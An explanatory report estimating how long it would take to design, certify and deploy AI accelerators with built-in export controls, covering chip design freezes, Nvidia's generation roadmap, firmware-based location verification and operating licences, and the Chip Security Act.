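# How long it would take to design, certify and roll out AI chips with built-in export controls

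## What is a governed chip generation, and what has to happen before one exists?

A governed chip generation is the first generation of AI chips in which every exported unit ships with working built-in controls. A built-in control is a feature that helps show where a chip is or limits who can use it. The United States already restricts which buyers and countries may receive advanced AI chips, but its officials have few ways to track a chip after it leaves the seller. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed building controls into the chips to help address this. How soon that could happen depends on chip engineering, security testing, regulation and how long older chips stay in service.

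### Accelerators, generations and export licences

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors, or GPUs, lead the market, and Google designs a rival called the TPU. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A few companies design them, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones. A regulator who wanted a feature in nearly every new accelerator would therefore have to persuade or compel only a handful of firms.

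A chip generation is a family of accelerators that share one architecture and stay on sale until the next family replaces them. Nvidia's H100 and H200 belong to its Hopper generation. Blackwell came next, and by early December 2026 Nvidia was selling the following generation, Vera Rubin, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Generations matter to any timetable because a company can add new circuits only when it designs a new chip, and can't add them to chips its customers have already installed.

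An export licence is the government's permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer and country. O'Gara and colleagues write that licences for accelerators are meant to limit military and surveillance use by adversaries. The main restrictions on China date from October 2022 and October 2023. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, used performance thresholds to define the restricted chips. The government can also approve sales case by case. Eastland reports that the Trump administration has allowed Chinese customers to buy H200s this way, but Nvidia says it has stopped selling them in China. Trump has opposed letting China buy Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips.

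These controls depend on someone being able to check where a chip is after the sale and notice if it is passed on through a third country, but as Ansari points out, they provide neither ability. As a result, diversion (the movement of a chip to a buyer or country its licence does not cover) is a documented problem of uncertain size. US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of accelerators have reached Chinese buyers through third parties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips on that scale, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

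Diversion is harder to prove. The nonprofit C4ADS has linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US and Singaporean authorities have investigated for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia counted every one of its GPUs there. Signed location reports from the chips would not settle every question in such a case, but they would give investigators better evidence than a count of GPUs.

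### Evidence of diversion and limits on use

The best-known way to produce such evidence is ping-based location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge over the internet. The chip signs a reply with its own unique secret key, and the server times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, that time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, light could have travelled about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip look farther away, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume it is somewhere it isn't allowed to be.

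Location checks would not stop a company from renting accelerators that sit lawfully in another country. Other proposals would limit use directly by requiring an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows down. Unlike an export licence, which is a document for the shipper, an operating licence is a piece of data for the chip. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence covers a set amount of computation on one numbered chip and carries a serial number so that the owner cannot use it twice. If a chip goes missing, the issuer withholds the next licence. Intel already runs a similar commercial scheme, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions on a chip.

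The Chip Security Act, a bill that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence package, uses the broader term "chip security mechanism", which covers any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that helps to show whether a chip has been diverted. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the text Representative Huizenga (2026) offered to the House, counts periodic on-site audits as such a mechanism and does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. A company could in principle satisfy that definition without building anything into the chip, so complying with the law would not necessarily mean shipping a governed generation.

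### What a trustworthy control needs inside the chip

A timed reply can be trusted only if it comes from the right chip running the right code. Every accelerator carries firmware, low-level code that its maker can update after sale, such as the code that starts the chip. To keep an owner from swapping in altered firmware, designers add a root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds its secret keys and checks that the firmware is genuine. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses the keys into the H100 at manufacture, and the chip verifies the signature on its firmware as it starts.

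A chip with a secret key can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity or state that an outsider can check. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of Google, which relies on this kind of on-chip security to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers install on their servers, runs on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but includes cryptographic attestation only on the last two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

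Chip companies designed most of these features to protect a chip's user from outsiders. In export control, the user may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it. The chip therefore needs physical protection, which comes in two main levels of strength.

A tamper-evident device is built so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. For instance, its mounting might show whether parts have been removed and put back. A tamper-proof device withstands interference without any inspection. One possible design is a sealed enclosure lined with a fine electrical mesh that senses an intrusion and erases the secret keys. Whether a device is tamper-proof depends on the attacker, since an enclosure that defeats a smuggler with a workshop may fail against a government laboratory that can edit circuits with an ion beam. Ansari argues that tamper evidence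 is the more sensible standard against states, because attacks of that kind do not scale to thousands of chips. However, tamper evidence works only if inspectors can get access to the chips.

### Three depths of control

Engineers can add a control at three depths.

The shallowest option is a firmware update to existing chips. A maker could issue signed code that requires an accelerator to get periodic authorisation to keep running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses this option. Such an update is only as secure as the root of trust already in the chip, and attackers can bypass the signature check on some devices by disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment.

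An add-on sits beside the accelerator, on its board or in its server. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate "guarantee processor" that would check everything that enters or leaves the accelerator. Both chips would sit inside an enclosure that wipes their keys if anyone tampers with it. A company could retrofit some add-ons, meaning fit them to chips or servers already built or sold. However, an attacker may find a separate part easier to detach than a circuit within the chip.

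The deepest change is to add new circuits to the silicon. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator, each of which would disable a piece of essential logic if valid licences stopped arriving. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add only about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of an H100. The obstacle is that nobody can add them to a chip that already exists.

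Software on the server is shallower than all of these, because whoever runs the server can alter or remove it. Fleet Intelligence is mostly software of this kind. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The requirement applies to only one class of customer and depends on an agent that the customer installs, and Nvidia has given no start date. Blackwell and Vera Rubin therefore have some of the parts of a governed generation, but neither qualifies as one.

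CNAS recommends adding protection in stages, starting with firmware-based operating licences on exported chips, then tamper-evident devices, then tamper-proofing in later generations. That seems right as engineering, but it means there is no single date when chips become "governed". A regulator who fears only careless resellers could accept a generation protected by firmware, while one who fears a foreign intelligence service would consider the same chips unprotected.

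### The five clocks

Five processes have to run before governed chips hold most of the computing power in use, and each keeps its own time.

The government is responsible for rule-making. The Commerce Department has to decide which mechanisms to require, publish a draft rule, hear objections and issue a final rule.

Design begins when engineers write down what the control must do. After the design freeze, they can no longer add a feature without delaying the chip generation. Later, at tape-out, the designer sends the finished design to the factory. If the first samples have a fault in the circuits, the company needs a respin, which means correcting the design, making new masks (the stencils that print the circuits) and going through the factory again.

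In certification, an outside party checks that the control works against a specified type of attacker. O'Gara and colleagues suggest auditing against AI chip standards modelled on FIPS, the US federal standards that already cover cryptographic hardware.

During the production ramp, the factory goes from its first saleable units to full volume. Replacement is the gradual change in the installed base, which is all the accelerators in use at a given time. Coverage measures this change as the share of the installed base's computing power that comes from accelerators with working controls.

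For a control that needs new silicon, the clocks fit together roughly like this:

```
Rule-making       ==============
Design               ===============T===
Certification              - - - - - - ========
Production ramp                          ==============
Replacement                                    ========================>

A               B

T      tape-out
- - -  review of documents and code, before sample chips exist
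A      first governed chip ships
B      governed chips hold most of the computing power in use
(order only; lengths are not to scale)
```

Rule-making and design can overlap. A company may start work before the rule is final, at the risk of building the wrong thing, or build in controls without any rule. A rule that arrives just after a design freeze is a problem, because chips of that generation can then comply only through firmware or an add-on. Certification can partly overlap with design. Evaluators can read the specification and firmware early, but they cannot attack a physical chip until the factory has made one, and a serious weakness found at that stage may force a respin. The production ramp has to wait for working silicon, but a maker could begin it before certification ends and hold back exports. This saves time if the chip passes but wastes a great deal of money if it fails.

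The maker can ship the first governed chip once it has production units, the chip has passed certification and, if the maker has chosen to wait for a final rule, that rule has been issued. Finishing one of these steps sooner brings the ship date forward only if that step would otherwise have finished last.

Replacement cannot begin until that first shipment, so point B comes long after point A. Suppose that accelerators with 100 units of computing power are in use when the first governed chip ships. If nobody retires any of them, governed chips will make up half of the total only when customers have installed 100 units of them, plus one more for every ungoverned unit added in the meantime. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about the period before A, when longer development means a larger pool of chips without controls. Huizenga's text would not apply to chips inside the United States,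 so a large part of the installed base could remain without controls permanently unless makers put them in every chip they sell.

Published estimates range from months (CNAS's most optimistic case) to about eight years (the top of the range Ansari cites). They differ largely because they assume different depths of control and end at different points between a first working version and widespread use.

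Firmware is the exception to this order. A signed update doesn't require a tape-out or manufacturing, and it can be installed on accelerators already in use, so coverage could in principle rise before anyone buys a new chip. However, owners have to install the update, and those with smuggled accelerators have a strong reason not to.

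## How long does a new accelerator take from first design to volume shipment?

A well-funded company usually needs about two to three years to take a new accelerator from first design to volume shipment. It probably stops accepting new features 18 to 24 months before the first production units ship. This cutoff matters more to a regulator than the total time, because a requirement that comes after it has to wait for a later chip.

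### From architecture to the design freeze

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, divides chip development into thirteen stages spread over several years. Development starts with planning, when managers decide what the chip is for and set targets for performance, power and cost. Architects then divide the chip into blocks, give each block a share of the area and work out how much data has to pass between them. A security block is easiest to add at this point, while the area and connections can still change.

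Chip companies seldom say how long these early stages take. In *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff (2023) modelled the time a chip needs to reach the market, but they left design time as an input for the user to supply. They saw no simple relation between a chip's architecture and how long it takes to design.

In logic design, engineers write register transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what every part of the circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock. According to Wong and colleagues, a company typically creates only 20–30% of this code in-house for a new chip and takes the rest from earlier designs or outside suppliers. An established firm therefore starts well ahead of a newcomer.

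Verification, which means checking that the design works as intended, can take up to 70% of the total effort. Engineers simulate the chip with millions of randomly generated inputs and compare the results with a reference model. For some blocks they instead use mathematical proof, which covers every possible input. Export controls need such proof more than most features do, because attackers will search for input sequences that the simulations missed.

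The team then freezes the design, after which it accepts no functional changes to the RTL except bug fixes that pass a strict review. In practice, engineers may still have to revise the code to fix a timing problem found during layout, but a new security block would not count as a bug fix.

Public figures for design time usually cover only the work up to tape-out. Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* describes a 400-square-millimetre AI chip that about 30 engineers taped out in 18 months. Synopsys says this usually takes more than 100 engineers three to four years. It sells the design software that Neuchips used, so the comparison probably makes the software look better than it is.

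### From the freeze to a packaged chip

In physical layout, software converts the RTL into logic gates, places them on the chip and routes the wires between them. Engineers check that signals arrive on time and that the layout meets the factory's rules. Ning and colleagues write that the time and cost of this phase grow exponentially as manufacturing processes become more advanced. Its length also depends on how many blocks are new and how many engineers can work in parallel. Meanwhile, the firmware team starts work using emulators, machines that imitate the unfinished chip, so the firmware half of a control can be developed before the chip is made.

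After tape-out, the factory has to turn the layout into masks. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large AI chip, puts this at two to three months for the most advanced processes.

Wafer fabrication is the best-documented stage. A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many copies of a chip, and it goes through thousands of processing steps. Wong and colleagues give a figure of three to four months for this stage. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites a 2021 industry figure of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Ning and colleagues found a range of 12 to 20 weeks in earlier work and assumed 20 weeks for a 5-nanometre process. A company that has not reserved factory capacity also has to wait for it, but Ning and colleagues assume no wait in their standard estimates.

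Next, a packaging firm tests the dies (the individual chips cut from the wafer) and assembles them into a package. An accelerator's package also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Ning and colleagues allow six weeks for testing and packaging, plus extra time if the dies are large or numerous. Modern accelerators have many large dies. AMD's MI455X, for example, combines 12 logic dies with its memory, according to Wong and colleagues. Assembly can't begin until every type of die has arrived.

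### From first silicon to volume

Wang distinguishes three kinds of testing. Engineers first check that the design works across different voltages, temperatures and software. They also need a set of tests that every manufactured unit must pass, and some systems go through long stress tests before customers rely on them. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, as Wong and colleagues note, so this stage often includes a respin.

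Server makers and cloud companies then have to qualify the chip, which means checking that it works with their own boards, racks and software. Nvidia shipped the first customer samples of its current generation, Vera Rubin, in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* (2026). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that production shipments began in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia therefore took between five and eight months to go from customer samples to production.

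Vera Rubin brought in about 17% of Nvidia's revenue in that first quarter. UDN's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* (2026), a Taiwanese press report, describes industry talk that a shortage of the newest HBM has pushed the main ramp from the end of 2026 into the first half of 2027. Blackwell servers would remain the mainstay until then. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but the delay is compatible with the revenue figure, because a company can sell $20 billion of a new product and still be months away from full volume.

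The model by Ning and colleagues helps explain the gap. Leaving out any queue, they calculate the time to produce an order as

```
production time = wafers ordered / wafers produced per month
                  + fabrication time for one batch
```

Suppose a company orders 60,000 wafers, which take 20 weeks to fabricate and arrive at a rate of 20,000 a month. The first wafers arrive after about four and a half months and the last after about seven and a half. A regulator would therefore have some chips with built-in controls at the earlier date, but they would start to have a meaningful effect closer to the later one.

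### How long before shipment does the design freeze?

Nvidia does not publish its freeze dates, but the timeline can be estimated from the length of each stage. Masks take two to three months, fabrication about three to four and a half, and packaging about one and a half. Nvidia then took five to eight months to get from customer samples to production. The total from tape-out to the first production shipment is roughly 12 to 17 months.

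The sum is a rough estimate. It leaves out the physical layout between the freeze and tape-out, and any tests the company runs before it sends samples to customers. It also doesn't count some time saved because a factory can start on a chip's lowest layers before it has every mask. A freeze 18 to 24 months before shipment is a reasonable planning assumption for a large commercial accelerator, but nobody has published a measurement that would confirm it.

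### How can a company launch every year?

The time between a company's launches is a poor guide to how long each chip took to develop. A company that needs three years for each chip can still launch one every year if it has about three in development at any time. Architects who finish one design move on to the next while other teams lay out and test the previous one. Wong and colleagues write that chip companies hold projects to strict deadlines partly to free engineers for the next project.

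IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang on Nvidia's "annual cadence" of new generations. If a generation means chips that share one architecture, the interval is longer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia introduces a new architecture about every two years and an upgraded version in between.

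Recent generations fit that description. Nvidia announced Hopper in March 2022 and began shipping it that autumn. It announced Blackwell in March 2024 and started production shipments around the end of that year. In November 2025, it was still reporting that cloud GPUs had sold out (NVIDIA, 2025). It launched the Rubin platform in January 2026, and customers had production units by October. Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap schedules Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a new architecture, Feynman, for 2028.

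Each of the three announcements came roughly seven to nine months before production shipments. With a freeze 18 to 24 months before shipment, the design had been closed for about a year when Nvidia announced it, so a regulator who waits until then to request a feature is far too late.

The late-2026 news does not change the order of Nvidia's roadmap, but it makes the dates less certain. UDN reports that Feynman is due to move to TSMC's A16 process, and that suppliers wonder whether its specifications and schedule will change after Huang's departure. *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The News International, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis finding that the new rack for Rubin Ultra has slipped by more than a year, which Nvidia denies. Suppliers quoted in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) did not expect the delay to change the chip roadmap.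 A late rack would not necessarily give a regulator more time to change the chip, since its circuits could already be final.

### A faster case: OpenAI's custom chip

Firms that design chips for their own use can move faster. OpenAI says it and Broadcom, which builds custom chips for other companies, took the Jalapeño accelerator from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* treats this as a possible break with normal timelines and reports that large-scale deployment is due to begin at the end of 2026. The nine-month figure is OpenAI's own and depends on when it counts initial design as having begun. Broadcom also contributed existing technology, and Jalapeño only has to run models, not train them.

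Even if the claim is exact, nine months is only part of the schedule. If masks, fabrication and packaging take as long as stated above, the first packaged chips would come back 16 to 18 months after the project began, with testing and installation still to follow. The total would be close to the 18 to 24 months that chip projects often take from start to installation in a data centre, according to Google's Jeff Dean in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019).

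Dean's whole project took no longer than 18 to 24 months, so the freeze does not always come that long before shipment. For a custom chip with one main customer, that gap may be closer to a year. The maker of such a chip could respond to a new rule sooner than Nvidia, which has to qualify its products with dozens of partners. But export rules mainly affect companies that sell chips abroad, so Nvidia's slower schedule is more relevant.

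Futurum Group notes that OpenAI's own models sped up part of the work on Jalapeño, which raises the possibility that AI will soon make all of these figures obsolete. Wang offers a simple way to think about it:

```
new schedule / old schedule = h + sum of (w / s) over all stages
```

Here *w* is a stage's share of the old schedule, *s* is how many times faster that stage becomes, and *h* is the added overhead. In Wang's central scenario, logic design becomes four times as fast and verification twice as fast. Layout speeds up by a quarter, post-silicon testing by a fifth and fabrication by only 3%. The whole project takes 32% less time. Wang made up these inputs to show how the arithmetic works, not as a forecast.

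In Wang's scenario, design and verification make up half of the old schedule and shrink by more than 57%, while the stages after the design freeze make up the other half and shrink by only about 12%, leaving overhead aside. At that rate, a 20-month gap between freeze and shipment would fall to about 17.5 months. Better AI tools would therefore let a company start a chip later and still finish on time, but they would do much less to shorten the time from freeze to shipment.

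Negele (2025) finds in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* that companies could probably shorten the time from tape-out to mass production further by spending more than currently makes commercial sense. A government that wanted chips with built-in export controls sooner could conceivably cover the extra cost.

### What does a missed freeze cost?

Suppose a government fixes its technical requirements on 1 December 2027, and a company ships a new accelerator every September and freezes each design either 18 or 24 months earlier. The launches below follow Nvidia's roadmap through 2028. The September dates and everything after 2028 are assumptions.

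| Launch | First shipment | Freeze with a 24-month lead | Freeze with an 18-month lead | Can it include the new requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra | September 2027 | September 2025 | March 2026 | No |
| Feynman | September 2028 | September 2026 | March 2027 | No |
| Unnamed 2029 chip | September 2029 | September 2027 | March 2028 | Only with an 18-month lead |
| Unnamed 2030 chip | September 2030 | September 2028 | March 2029 | Yes |

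Feynman misses the requirement in both cases. On these assumptions, its design is either already frozen in early December 2026 or will be within a few months, so even a rule issued now would probably come too late to add new circuits.

The first chip that could comply ships in September 2029 with an 18-month lead, or in September 2030 with a 24-month lead. The 18-month lead would give engineers less than four months to turn the requirement into verified RTL, which is only realistic if they started before the rule was final.

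If Nvidia keeps to its pattern, the 2029 chip will be an upgraded Feynman and the 2030 chip will have a new architecture. Feynman chips from 2028 would have no new circuits for the control, and some would probably still be on sale in 2029. Unless Nvidia stopped exporting them, the first generation to count as governed, with the control in every exported unit, would be Feynman's successor in 2030, even with the shorter lead.

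If the design freezes 18 months before launch, a requirement that the government finishes in time for the March 2028 freeze can go into the chips launched in September 2029. If the government finishes it in April, it goes into the September 2030 launch, so a one-month delay in the rule delays shipment by a year. Finishing early may not help, because a rule fixed in November 2027 would lead to the same shipping dates as one fixed in December.

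The delay could be even longer. Rubin Ultra's main changes over Rubin include a package with four compute dies and more memory, and a company might make changes like these without redesigning the security circuits. If those circuits could be changed only in a new architecture, missing its design freeze by a month would mean a two-year delay.

In general, the wait from a final requirement to the first compliant shipment is at least the freeze lead (the time from design freeze to shipment) and at most that lead plus one full launch interval. With annual launches, the wait is 18 to 36 months, and it averages 24 to 30 months if the rule's date is unrelated to the company's launch schedule. With launches every two years, the range is 18 to 48 months and the average is 30 to 36. Any design work done after the rule is final adds to these times.

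A company could delay a launch to add the feature, but Wong and colleagues estimate that even a three-month delay costs billions of dollars. The company could instead design a separate export chip outside the main cycle. Nvidia may be doing something similar for commercial reasons. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) relays an analyst's report that the Rubin CPX, an accelerator Nvidia announced in 2025, will arrive in early 2027 with a different type of memory, which would probably require an entirely new chip design. If the report is right, a large company can fit a substantial redesign between its main launches when it expects enough sales. An export version would require another set of masks, costing tens of millions of dollars, and would take engineers away from the next generation.

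### Do major changes really take two to three years?

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports that opponents of the Chip Security Act object to its 180-day deadline, arguing that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years.

The claim is reasonable as an average for new silicon at a company like Nvidia, since it matches the wait of 24 to 30 months calculated above for annual launches. But most of that time depends little on the size of the change. A small security block has to go through the same layout, masks, fabrication and qualification as a new arithmetic unit, and missing the freeze delays both equally. A control that is simple to design may therefore still take more than 180 days to ship.

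Development times vary widely around the average. Dean's 18 to 24 months suggests that an experienced company with a captive customer can finish sooner. Synopsys's usual three to four years, which runs only to tape-out, suggests that many other companies take at least the average time. Tom's Hardware infers from Nvidia's latest roadmap that the company has cut its CPU development cycle from four years to two.

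The claim is much weaker as an objection to the bill, because the bill covers firmware as well as new circuits. According to Transformer, Petrie thinks Nvidia's processors already contain the key that location checks would need.

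## What could firmware add to chips that already exist, and how soon?

Firmware could add two controls, ping-based location verification and operating licences, to accelerators that customers already own. If the key is already on the chip, the rest of a location check is mostly code. Engineers could probably write the code for either control in three to six months. Testing it and getting cooperative customers to install it would bring the total to six to 18 months for location checks and 12 to 18 months for licences.

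### How a location check works

The check relies on landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out the basic scheme. An unsigned outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on it and adds practical steps. A check would go roughly like this:

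1. The machine that houses the accelerator opens an encrypted connection to a landmark. The accelerator proves its identity with a certificate that its maker issued at the factory.
2. The landmark sends its challenge, a random number that nobody can predict, and the accelerator signs it. Most accelerators can't run the internet connection themselves, so the machine's main processor (the CPU) passes the signed reply along. The CPU must never get hold of the key.
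3. The landmark measures the round trip on its own clock. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result because that one includes the least congestion.
4. Other landmarks near the chip's claimed location do the same. Each result draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of the circles.

The size of each circle comes from a simple formula:

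```
maximum distance = signal speed x round-trip time / 2
```

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The earlier limit of 1,500 kilometres is based on the speed of light in a vacuum, so it would hold even if an owner found a route faster than fibre, such as a laser link.

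Routers, congestion and detours all add delay, which can only loosen this limit and make the circle bigger. In an example from IAPS, a ping between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A round trip of 356 milliseconds gives a limit of 35,600 kilometres, and no two places on Earth are that far apart. That limit is useless for locating a chip, but the delay doesn't make a distant chip look close.

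IAPS also gives an example in Japan, with a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka and can't be in China. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 milliseconds. That would only show that the chip was within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka, and the regulator would have a reason to investigate.

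If the limit is calculated with the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, which is just far enough to include Shanghai. A regulator who wanted this more cautious limit would need a landmark in Tokyo as well. Landmarks also have to be close to the chips wherever a restricted country is nearby. If the nearest restricted territory is 300 kilometres from a landmark, that landmark can clear a chip only when the reply arrives in under 3 milliseconds. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

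The unsigned outline proposes getting smaller circles by having landmarks ping each other, plotting delay against known distance, and drawing a curve that about 95% of the observations fall below. The circles would then be statistical estimates rather than physical limits. A chip on an unusually direct private fibre line might be outside its circle, because the curve is drawn from ordinary internet traffic. It would be safer to use the physical limit to clear a chip and the curve only to decide which chips to examine more closely.

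### How an operating licence works in firmware

A location check gives a regulator information but leaves the chip running. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal licensing scheme that would also stop the chip. Petrie calls it offline licensing because the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Each licence is a small file that lets one chip, identified by its number, run for a set number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock). The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key.

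After its usual firmware check at start-up, the chip looks for a stored licence. The licence must carry the chip's ID, a valid signature, a reasonable allowance of cycles, and a number higher than any licence the chip has used before. If the licence passes, the chip records its number, adds its cycles to the chip's remaining allowance and runs normally. The allowance counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no further computing.

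Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.75 billion cycles a second, roughly the clock speed of an H100, the licence would last about six and a half days.

Licence reuse is hard to prevent, because an owner who could erase the chip's record of old licences could run it forever on one file. Petrie's preferred defence is to record each licence in eFuses, tiny links that the chip can burn once and never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. With 100 eFuses and one licence every six and a half days, it would run out in less than two years. To last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days of use, or more if the owner restarts the chip often, because a restart cancels the rest of the current licence. Longer licences are less trouble for honest owners, but they also let a stolen chip run for longer.

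Petrie offers an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. Each time it starts, the chip would generate a request containing random data, and the regulator would sign it and send it back. The chip then wouldn't need a permanent record of old licences, though the system would be more complicated.

### What existing chips already have

The two controls share most of their foundations. Both need rollback protection, which stops a chip from loading older versions of its firmware.

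| Feature | Use in a location check | Use in an operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Unique secret key | Signs each reply | Signs proof that the owner installed the update |
| Firmware verification | Keeps altered code away from the key | Stops the owner from deleting the licence check |
| Rollback protection | Blocks old versions with known flaws | Blocks old versions that need no licence |
| Protected permanent memory | Holds the key | Also records used licences |
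| Usage meter | Not needed | Counts clock cycles |
| Network connection | Needed for every check | Not needed |

The H100 already verifies its firmware, and Nvidia's product brief also lists rollback protection. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, infers from this that the chip has all the essential features for licensing, but he couldn't tell how much secure memory is free to record used licences. IAPS thinks the security modules on existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support location checks after a firmware update. Petrie says the update wouldn't be much work for Nvidia (Mulligan, 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

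Rollback protection matters most on the day of the update, because an owner could otherwise escape the licence check by reinstalling the previous firmware. That firmware carries Nvidia's genuine signature, so the chip would normally accept it. The update therefore has to raise the minimum version number the chip will accept, and the chip should then prove with an attestation that the number has changed. But if the new version contains a serious flaw, owners can't go back to the old one, and their chips remain open to attack until they install a fix.

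### The H100 demonstration

Location checks have already worked on real hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) describes how a small team of data-centre security specialists located an H100 by timing its replies. They used only off-the-shelf software, and generalist engineers built the prototype in a few weeks. According to Transformer, the landmark servers that timed the replies ran in Google's data centres, on its Cloud Run service.

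If off-the-shelf software was enough, a cooperative owner may not need new firmware. Nvidia's firmware would matter more for a check that owners cannot easily remove. The demonstration is weaker evidence on accuracy. The Foundation, which supports the bill, cites a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 kilometres), but for ping-based methods in general. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites research that achieved an accuracy of 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar accuracy in the United States with 450.

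The Foundation treats a median error of 60 miles as near-perfect accuracy for identifying which country a chip is in. That seems fair for a chip in the middle of Australia, but it is too generous near a border, because half of the errors are larger than 60 miles.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a similar system. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the company had shown it privately but had not yet released it (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, The Standard). The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, measures the communication delay between a customer's GPUs and servers that Nvidia runs. It also uses the GPUs' confidential computing features, which protect data and code while the chip is working on them.

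Customers had to choose to install Nvidia's tracking software. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares its accuracy to that of IP geolocation, which websites use to guess a visitor's location from an internet address. Nvidia did not mention location in its statement to Tom's Hardware for *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. The company said the software monitored the "health, integrity, and inventory" of a customer's GPUs.

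Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reported that Blackwell would get the tracking software first, while Nvidia studied whether it could support Hopper and the older Ampere generation. Hopper later got the software, but without attestation, so a retrofit can be installed on older chips but give a regulator weaker evidence about them.

Almost a year passed between the first reports of the software and Nvidia's decision to require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Engineering probably explains only part of that delay, since Nvidia could already demonstrate a version in 2025. It could have made the software compulsory earlier, but customers had privacy concerns and Chinese regulators were asking whether it amounted to a backdoor.

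### Is it "potentially infeasible"?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

However, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalled that Nvidia staff responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said this in a 12 November interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

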